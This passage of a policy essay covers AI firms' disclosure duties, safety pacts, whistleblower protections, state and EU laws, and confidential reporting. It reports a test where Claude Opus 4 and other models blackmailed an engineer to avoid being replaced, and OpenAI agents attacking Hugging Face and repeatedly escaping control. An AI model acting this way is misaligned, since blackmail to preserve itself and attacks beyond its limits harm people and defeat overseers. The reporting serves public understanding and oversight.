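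Critics doubt that the companies will police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that their consequences will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risk. In response to Sacks, safety advocates say that security laws apply only after the damage is done. Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

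Khanna's objection matters most for cooperation. Under the Accord, auditors report their findings to the company's board, and nothing in the four layers requires the company to share them with the government, its rivals or the public. Directors will probably learn more than they do now, and a director who has read a bad report cannot later claim ignorance. But outsiders will have to rely on the company's account of the report unless another law makes it public.

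The Accord is still easier to check in some ways than the White House commitments of 2023. By January, journalists can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, which is a simpler question than whether its controls are "robust". NPR notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, so the requirement to hire an auditor may change little at a firm that already works with one.

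The companies can take back nearly everything they gave up, and the government can still legislate if they disappoint it. But Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" the technology's growth, so the companies had little reason to fear new federal rules soon. They also have allies in his administration. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports the president. The donation gives another reason to doubt the Accord to the 73% of Americans who worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm, though it doesn't show that the money influenced the agreement.

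The Accord also bears on the competition-law problem. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who urged people to be suspicious of AI companies seeking antitrust exemptions, is a vice-chair of the task force. His involvement may make the six rivals feel safer about their agreement to meet regularly and set standards, though he cannot stop customers from suing them.

### A restriction that Anthropic kept

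Four days before Amodei signed the Accord, Anthropic lost a court case against the US defence department. The case arose because Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

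Each side had a serious argument. Amodei said that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, an agency could lawfully buy millions of people's location and browsing records and use a model to combine them. The department argued that elected governments and the law should decide what armed forces may do, and that commanders can't easily depend on a tool whose maker may object to how they use it.

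On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The restriction also covers defence contractors' work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful in August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a national-security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. The court delayed the effect of its ruling,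 and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of commitment than any of the pledges in companies' safety frameworks, because the company knew what it was likely to lose and refused anyway. The $200 million contract was a small part of that loss. Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and $200 million is 0.01% of that. The official label may cost the company more, because it can worry other customers. According to a report in The News International, Anthropic had warned that government pressure could hurt its customer relationships.

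The consequences for Anthropic also depended on what its rivals did. On 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline expired, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Sam Altman said that this agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If so, the department was willing to accept similar limits in some form, and the dispute was partly over who would interpret them. If every leading developer had insisted on Anthropic's wording, the department would have found it much harder to exclude them all.

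Other companies may conclude from this that it is safer not to write limits into government contracts. They may also have doubts about sharing information, because Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the department, is now another vice-chair of the task force that oversees the Accord. A company that tells the task force about a weakness is also telling someone with a say in military purchasing. But there is no sign that the department used anything Anthropic had told government testers, and the dispute was about how the military could use the models, not about safety disclosures.

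### Researchers who need the company's permission

Companies have less to gain from civil society than from governments. *Going Public*, a 2023 study by Lara Groves and colleagues, showed this for one kind of cooperation by examining why commercial AI laboratories seldom involve the public in designing their systems. A developer might, for example, ask patients how a medical chatbot should deliver bad news. The nine practitioners and experts interviewed for the study thought such work was good for society. But it was expensive and scattered between teams, it gave participants no power over decisions, and companies had no incentive to be open about it.

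Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the finding fits the disclosure theory. Few customers choose a chatbot because its maker consulted the public, and a company that publishes the details invites complaints that it asked the wrong people or ignored their answers. When a company withholds those details, other companies can't learn from the exercise, and the people who took part can't tell whether it changed anything.

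Researchers who want to test a model can use it as ordinary customers do, but they can't see the training data, the versions that staff use or the records of what other people ask. The company may change the model during a study. Its terms of use may forbid the tests that matter most, such as trying to make the model give dangerous advice, and it can close the account of anyone who runs them. Social media companies have done this to researchers. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site, saying that they had collected users' data without permission.

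Several developers run programmes that give researchers free or deeper access. These are useful, but the company chooses who takes part, which can distort the results even if every researcher is honest. Suppose 100 studies are proposed, and half would find a serious problem. If the company approves 40% of those and 80% of the rest, 60 studies go ahead and only 20 report a serious problem. A reader would think that a third of studies find one, when the true share is half.

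In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for people who test AI in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers followed agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting a flaw before publishing it. Someone independent of the company could decide who qualifies. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

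The idea comes from computer security, where many firms already make such promises to people who report flaws in their software. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. It is less clear whether this policy covers someone who tests whether a chatbot discriminates or encourages self-harm, since neither is a security flaw in the ordinary sense. The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing.

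A ban in the terms of use does little to stop criminals and mostly deters people who read the terms and must answer to a university's lawyers. Companies may object that criminals would pose as researchers, but independent vetting would catch some of them, and a researcher who stole data or attacked real users would lose the protection.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profit groups

Developers can also demand information from their critics. In 2025 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing to stop the company from changing its structure. OpenAI used the case to send subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents, to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it, according to NBC News.

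Encode, an advocacy group with three staff, was one of them. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home during dinner in August. The subpoena covered information about Musk, but also private messages about a California AI safety bill that Encode had campaigned for. The head of another group, the Midas Project, said insurers later declined to cover the group because of the subpoena.

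OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that several groups had opposed the restructuring soon after Musk did, and that Encode had filed a court brief supporting Musk. OpenAI wanted to know who funded the groups and whether they had coordinated with Musk, who owns a competing AI company. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

OpenAI could reasonably try to find out whether a rival was paying for an apparently independent campaign against it, and Musk had given $10 million to another of the groups, the Future of Life Institute, a decade earlier. But Kwon's stated reason does not explain why OpenAI needed a small group's messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

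Even when a subpoena is justified, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford the legal fees, while a group of three people may spend weeks responding. Subpoenas may have a wider effect on sources. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had asked for its contacts with journalists and former employees, and an employee who hears of such a request will hesitate to tell a campaign group anything.

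### What employees can say

Employees can correct some of what outsiders get wrong, because they know if their company skipped tests or its managers ignored warnings. For years OpenAI put financial pressure on departing employees to stay silent. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company asked them to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

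Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former staff from the promise. Anthropic later acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained terms against criticism, and said it would not enforce them.

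Such a term distorts what the public hears even if few people sign it, because it silences the people with complaints. If ten people leave a company, four of them worried about safety, and three of the four sign, outsiders will hear from one worried person and six contented ones. Because of the secrecy clause, nobody could correct for this.

Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers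 of AI did not involve breaking the law.

Some governments have since introduced protections for whistleblowers. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it each month what they are doing about the report. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

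California's protection is narrow. It applies to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who sees a faked test result must rely on more general laws. It does not cover disclosures to the press, so whoever gave the New York Times the emails in which OpenAI staff warned about poor monitoring could not rely on it. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect AI whistleblowers across the United States, but in September 2026 Duball described Congress as still at an impasse over AI.

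Legal protection doesn't replace lost income, and employees who hold shares in their company lose money if their warning lowers its value. Employees who give warnings can also be wrong. The News International reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His statement is some evidence of the mood inside the company, but an official deciding whether to intervene would learn more from a test result or a dated email, which someone else can check.

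### What missing information costs each side

A government that can't tell careful developers from careless ones has to treat them alike. Suppose one developer has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident and another has a 10% chance. A regulator that knows only the average will write rules for a 6% risk. The careful developer then pays for precautions it doesn't need, while the careless one takes too few. Withholding safety information thus hurts careful developers too, though it may hurt them less than publishing details that their rivals can use.

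When AI developers withhold information, researchers can study only the systems they can access, which skews the scientific record towards public chatbots. Software firms and public health agencies have less time to prepare. Employees may choose a company for safety practices it doesn't have.

Outsiders sometimes give companies good reason to be wary. American policy on government testing went from compulsory reporting to none, and then to voluntary review, in less than three years. A company that shares information because of one government's promises cannot know what the next government will do with it. The defence department's treatment of Anthropic may have been lawful in part, but it also showed how quickly a customer can become an opponent. Some non-profit groups use the information they obtain in lawsuits, as they are entitled to. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for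 example, helped bring a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Duball.

The press can also punish candour. In May 2025 Anthropic published a test in which its new model, Claude Opus 4, was given information that engineers were about to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the model few other options, but many news outlets reported in their headlines only that its AI blackmailed people. A month later the company ran a similar test on models from several developers. Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Until those results came out, news coverage had linked the problem only to Anthropic, which had tested for it. Reporters could have reduced this penalty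 by asking the other developers whether they had run the same test.

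## Laws that require disclosure

No law required Anthropic to publish its blackmail test, or its rivals to do the same. A disclosure law can apply the same requirement to all of them. The European Union has had such a law for AI developers since August 2025, and California has had one since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also enacted one, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

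### What a legal duty changes

If the law requires a company to disclose a bad result, withholding it is illegal rather than just open to criticism, and a prosecutor can demand the company's records.

Disclosure also hurts a company less if its rivals have to disclose too. Suppose a developer loses 20 when a rival learns from its published test methods, and gains 15 from reading the rival's. It loses 20 if it publishes alone, but only 5 if both must publish. Requiring both to publish also keeps either from standing out as the company with alarming results.

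How well a disclosure law works depends partly on the penalty for breaking it. If a bad result would cost a company $50 million in sales and the fine for hiding it is $1 million, a company that cares only about money will hide it even if it is sure to be caught. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $500 million to deter that company. Real companies also fear investigations, angry staff and the embarrassment of breaking the law, so a small fine can still have some effect.

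A company can also comply while telling outsiders very little. It can describe its tests so vaguely that nobody can judge them, black out the important parts as trade secrets, or skip a test whose result it would have to publish.

### Three laws compared

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI, and developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

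The table draws on the EU's Act and Code and on the texts of the state laws, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California | New York, as amended | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties for the most advanced, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations |
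| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | The same | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| What goes only to the authority | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same | Technical documentation on request; for the most advanced models, full safety documents and incident reports |
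| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same danger | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What they may black out | Trade secrets, and details that could harm security or public safety | The same | Commercial secrets, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
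| Position in December 2026 | In force | Not yet in force | In force; the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |

A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶.

New York copied most of California's text but made some important changes. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" matters such as testing and security, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers fund the office, which can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

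Europe relies more on private disclosure. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a form on which developers record details such as a model's design and number of parameters. The Commission's AI Office sees this information only on request, and must state the request's legal basis and purpose. Companies that build products on the model are also entitled to some of it, normally within 14 days of asking. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing the rest. Signing the Code is optional, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act.

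Both American laws also give developers' own promises some legal force. A large developer can be fined for breaking its published safety framework. It can still change the framework, and even withdraw promises, without penalty if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Because SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks, it gives them a reason to write vaguely: a company accused of breaking a vague rule can claim that it meant something else. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that this rating triggered a requirement for extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also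 work autonomously for long periods.

### An attack that California's law did not cover

California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts, but the risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls also counts, but only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The intruders at Hugging Face reached five customer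 datasets, and nobody was hurt.

Under the same definition, a developer need not report the theft of its model weights unless the theft leads to an injury or something worse. A report made at that point comes too late for the state to warn people before anyone is hurt.

The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had a wider definition. It covered model behavior that the user had not requested and critical failures of a developer's controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Pho's outlet that Newsom should have chosen that version. New York has adopted California's narrow definition, but the state's new office could require more reports.

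OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but that August it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company may have changed its mind about the danger. It also had a commercial reason, because it was already disclosing its own incidents under pressure and a stronger law would make its rivals disclose theirs.

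Even under a wider definition, the deadline would run only from when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have less to report. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days afterwards. New York's deadline runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This stops a company from delaying its formal conclusion, but it doesn't stop the company from monitoring its models poorly.

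### What the first filings and lawsuits show

It is too early to say how much the public has learned because of these laws. The best measurement of openness, the 2025 index by Wan and colleagues, came out before SB 53 took effect. In it, companies that had signed the EU's Code were slightly more open than those that had not. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to how companies describe the distribution and use of their models. But companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

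The documents California requires are also similar to what the leading developers already published. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. A developer can put the required summaries in the technical report it issues with a new model. The law probably changes most for companies that used to publish little, and it makes it harder for any company to stop publishing.

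The public cannot yet see how many incidents developers have reported to California. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later.

The information companies redact can be the most useful. METR, for example, needed the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report to calculate how close the company was to its research threshold. SB 53 requires a developer to describe what kind of information it has redacted and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. The company decides what counts as a trade secret, but the attorney general could later check whether it was telling the truth.

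California Attorney General Rob Bonta has had trouble getting information from OpenAI by subpoena. On 16 November 2026 he sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it had misled the public about its safeguards. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) also accuses OpenAI of "stonewalling" his investigation, saying that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents.

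OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It had told the public about only 27 of those incidents, even after it had begun to publish incidents voluntarily. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026) covered one such voluntary disclosure, which described six cases.

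OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major developer has found, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The claims have not been tested in court. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, but it is also an argument for requiring the same disclosures from every developer.

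Bonta brought the case under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law carries penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once for each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. It could also count misleading statements to individual customers, which would make the total much larger. The state's demands that OpenAI change its practices and give up profits probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

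### Training data as a trade secret

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must include where the data came from, roughly how much there is and whether any of it is under copyright. The law took effect in January 2026 and makes no exception for trade secrets.

Elon Musk's xAI sued to block California's training data law a few days before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public". A rival could save months of expensive experiments if it knew which sources had worked. But a writer can't find out whether xAI used a book without permission unless xAI says so.

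American courts have sometimes taken such claims seriously. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so a government that discloses one may owe compensation. But Monsanto could not claim compensation for data it had submitted knowing that the government might disclose them. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have required tobacco companies to reveal the ingredients of each brand.

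In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. He accepted that details of a dataset could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the law would expose any. It is difficult for a company to explain what is secret without revealing it, but courts can address this by reading the evidence in private.

Lawmakers can avoid much of the conflict by requiring developers to name broad sources in a public summary and give the exact list to a regulator in confidence. The writer would still need someone with access to that list to search it for the book.

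### What investors have a right to know

Securities law also requires some AI companies to disclose information, and its penalties are a stronger deterrent. A company that sells shares to the American public must file a prospectus describing its business, finances and main risks. If the prospectus misstates a material fact, or omits one it was required to include, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

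This liability helps explain why Anthropic used its share-sale documents to warn of existential risks and report that it had crossed its research threshold.

But investors and the public may consider different things important. Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $500 billion of damage to other people, and courts would make the developer pay $20 billion. The public's expected loss is $5 billion. Investors' expected loss from the payment is $200 million, or 0.01% of the company's value, which they might reasonably ignore. They would care more if the accident also led governments to ban the product.

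Listed companies must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information. If a developer's AI agents damaged only someone else's computers, the developer might have nothing to report under it, although it might still have to warn investors about any resulting lawsuits.

A company can avoid most of these duties by not selling shares to the public. According to Basu, Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors can also demand information, but they usually agree to keep it confidential.

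### Federal law and the states

Congress had not passed its own disclosure law for frontier developers by early December 2026, though its members had proposed several ways to regulate them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release and to hand over information on request, which could include code, training data and model weights. Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would give officials far more information than the state laws do, but little of it would go directly to the public.

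The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The same order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs the courts, a federal agency with the necessary powers or Congress to block or override these laws.

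Developers have a fair complaint if fifty states require different forms about the same model. A single federal law would save them work, but a weak one that overrode state laws could leave the public knowing less. California's SB 53 offers a compromise for incident reports by letting the state accept compliance with a federal standard at least as strict as its own, even if developers send the reports only to the federal government. New York has a similar rule but requires developers to send it copies.

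### Whether the duties are worth their cost

The paperwork is a small burden for the largest companies. A compliance team costing $10 million a year would take 2% of revenue at a developer just above the $500 million threshold, but only 0.03% at one with $30 billion. The threshold spares small firms this burden, but it also leaves out a small firm that trains a dangerous model. Such a firm must still report incidents, though the law's fines apply only to large developers.

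Critics also worry that an official who receives a well-written summary every three months may wrongly assume that the company has its risks under control. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, accepts that the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and says that California must become better at checking them. It defends the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. One author now works for the office that receives the incident reports and another works for Anthropic, so both have a stake in the question.

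Economic theory supports the objection that disclosure laws discourage testing. In 1985 the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that sellers may stop testing their products if they have to publish every result. In Dye's model with scores from 0 to 100, a company gained about 17 points on average by testing, because it could hide a bad score. If companies must publish every score, outsiders know that a silent company ran no test, so they rate it at the average, 50. A company that tests can also expect an average of 50, so it gains nothing and loses the cost of the test.

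Lawmakers can require developers to test their models as well as disclose the results. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and then do what they have described, but lets them choose the tests.

Experience in other fields suggests that it matters which measures a law requires developers to disclose. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart-surgery patients by hospital and surgeon. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that providers responded by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. An AI developer could similarly improve its published record by choosing easier tests.

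Even apparent successes can be doubtful. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and a well-known study found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found no good evidence that the grades caused the drop, because a salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier figures. Nobody has yet shown whether AI developers test more or less because of the new disclosure laws.

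### Keeping the government's choices open

Even a law that doesn't change what companies do could be useful if it prepares governments to act later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the knowledge, staff and legal powers to regulate well if they have to. The paper applies the reasoning about option value to governments, since a mistaken early rule may be hard to remove. But a government that starts hiring experts only once the danger is obvious will be too late, because building a competent institution takes years.

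Personal computers soon made a 1992 American law on home taping mostly obsolete. More recently, the definition of an incident in California's SB 53 proved too narrow within a year, when it did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of who and what the law covers, but it is not required to do so for the definition of an incident. New York's office can respond more quickly because it can add reporting requirements itself.

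Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on this preparation, even if 95% of the money were likely to be wasted. Whether such spending is justified depends on the size of the possible loss. A programme with a 5% chance of preventing 1% of a $1 trillion loss is worth $500 million, which is too little to justify spending $1 billion. If the possible loss were $100 trillion, the same programme would be worth $50 billion. They assume the stakes are at least as large as those of the industrial revolution, and concede that readers who don't share this assumption will find their argument less convincing.

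The case for delaying stricter rules is weaker if companies can do irreversible harm in the meantime. Winter and Bullock accept that if the danger becomes serious and imminent, gathering information will no longer be enough. Governments would then need both the power to stop a company and the knowledge to decide when to use it. None of the three laws requires a developer to get official approval before training a model.

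## Confidential reporting, outside audits and technical proof

Disclosure laws let companies black out trade secrets and security details, but a company seldom needs to hide these from everyone. A hygiene inspector sees a restaurant's whole kitchen, while the public sees a grade on the door and competitors never see the recipes. Several proposals for AI would similarly have a trusted party, or in some cases a mathematical procedure, check the secret information and pass on only what others need. In Ding's model of safety warnings, a confidential channel also gives rivals less reason to speed up.

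### Reports that only some people see

Kolt and colleagues designed a reporting scheme in which each recipient gets what it can use and little more.

| Recipient | What it receives | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Everything, including details of current and planned training runs | Asks for more information, runs or requests further tests, consults its security and health specialists, updates the rules |
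| Other developers in the scheme | Risks, incidents and safeguards | Test their own models for the same danger and improve their safeguards |
| Independent experts | The same as other developers | Advise developers and the government, including on what developers should report |

A developer whose model was good at hacking would tell the government which datasets, cloud providers and data centres it had used. Other developers and the experts would get the test results, descriptions of any incidents and an account of the safeguards, but not the model's design.

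Only developers that send reports receive them. This gives a company a reason to join and stops it from learning about its rivals' failures while reporting none of its own. It doesn't make the company candid, since a member can report only three trivial faults a year and still receive the other members' reports.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest that companies pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments as long as they report in good faith. The incentive to report would weaken as the deposit was repaid. If a company deposits $100 million and recovers $20 million a year, it has $100 million at stake in the first year but only $20 million in the fifth. If reporting a finding would cost $50 million, a company certain of being caught hiding it would report it in the first three years but hide it in the last two.

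Rivals would receive some reports without the reporting company's name, and a change in the law could protect companies from liability for taking part. That protection should cover reporting an accident but not the accident itself. Otherwise, a careless company could avoid paying for the damage by reporting it.

The scheme depends most on the government, which has to keep the secrets, understand them, act on them and stay impartial. In 2024 Kolt and colleagues named a new American testing institute as a likely recipient, but its small budget and lack of a permanent leader now make it a doubtful choice. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors were also based. This may help explain why the scheme protects trade secrets so thoroughly, and it suggests at least some people in the industry could accept it.

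### An alarm for dangerous capabilities

In 2024, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed an early warning system based on how security researchers handle software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to write a fix, often 90 days, and then publishes the flaw.

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model can add safeguards, but it can't stop other developers' models from acquiring the same ability. Under the proposal, any developer, outside tester or academic who finds such an ability reports it to a government coordinator, who passes the report to the agencies and companies that can prepare. If a model could help design a virus, these might include health agencies and firms that make DNA to order, which could screen their customers more strictly.

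Confidential reporting mainly helps by giving defenders more time to prepare. Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous ability 90 days before it announces its model, and a rival releases a similar model 16 days after the announcement, as OpenAI did after the Mythos warning. Defenders told on the day of discovery would have 106 days to prepare for the rival's model, instead of the 16 they would have if they learned of the ability from the announcement.

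Anthropic ran a private version of this with Project Glasswing, but it chose the defenders itself. A public coordinator could include firms that the developer has no commercial reason to help.

### Why pilots report their mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

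The American aviation regulator then set up a confidential reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports since 1976, removing the names and passing on the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

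In AI, as in aviation, whoever receives the reports should not also be able to punish the sender. The comparison is weaker in other respects. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a developer's name from a report may do little to hide who sent it. If five developers belong to a scheme and a reported ability is ten times as likely to come from the leader as from any one of the others, readers can be 71% sure that it came from the leader.

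Pilots also report unintended slips that they would like others to avoid. A company that cuts its testing short to meet a launch date has made a decision, so immunity for honest mistakes doesn't fit. An airline gains little technical knowledge from a rival's near miss, whereas competitors may learn how far an AI developer has got from its report of a new capability. Airliner crashes can't be hidden, and independent investigators examine them and publish their findings, so aviation does not rely on confidential reports alone.

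### What happens in an audit

An external audit goes further than a report because the auditor can look for things the company has not mentioned. The company and the auditor first agree on the scope. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), for example, examined how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents as of 21 July and left out changes then in progress. A narrow scope is often sensible, but it lets a company advertise a good result for one system as if it applied to all its systems.

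They then decide what the auditor may see. Rein and Kaufman could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and interview about a dozen researchers and engineers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. An auditor who sees only a report can judge whether its argument is coherent but can hardly check the facts behind it.

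The auditor must also be independent enough to report unfavorable findings. Its independence depends on who pays it, who can end the audit, and whether it needs the company's goodwill to get its next job.

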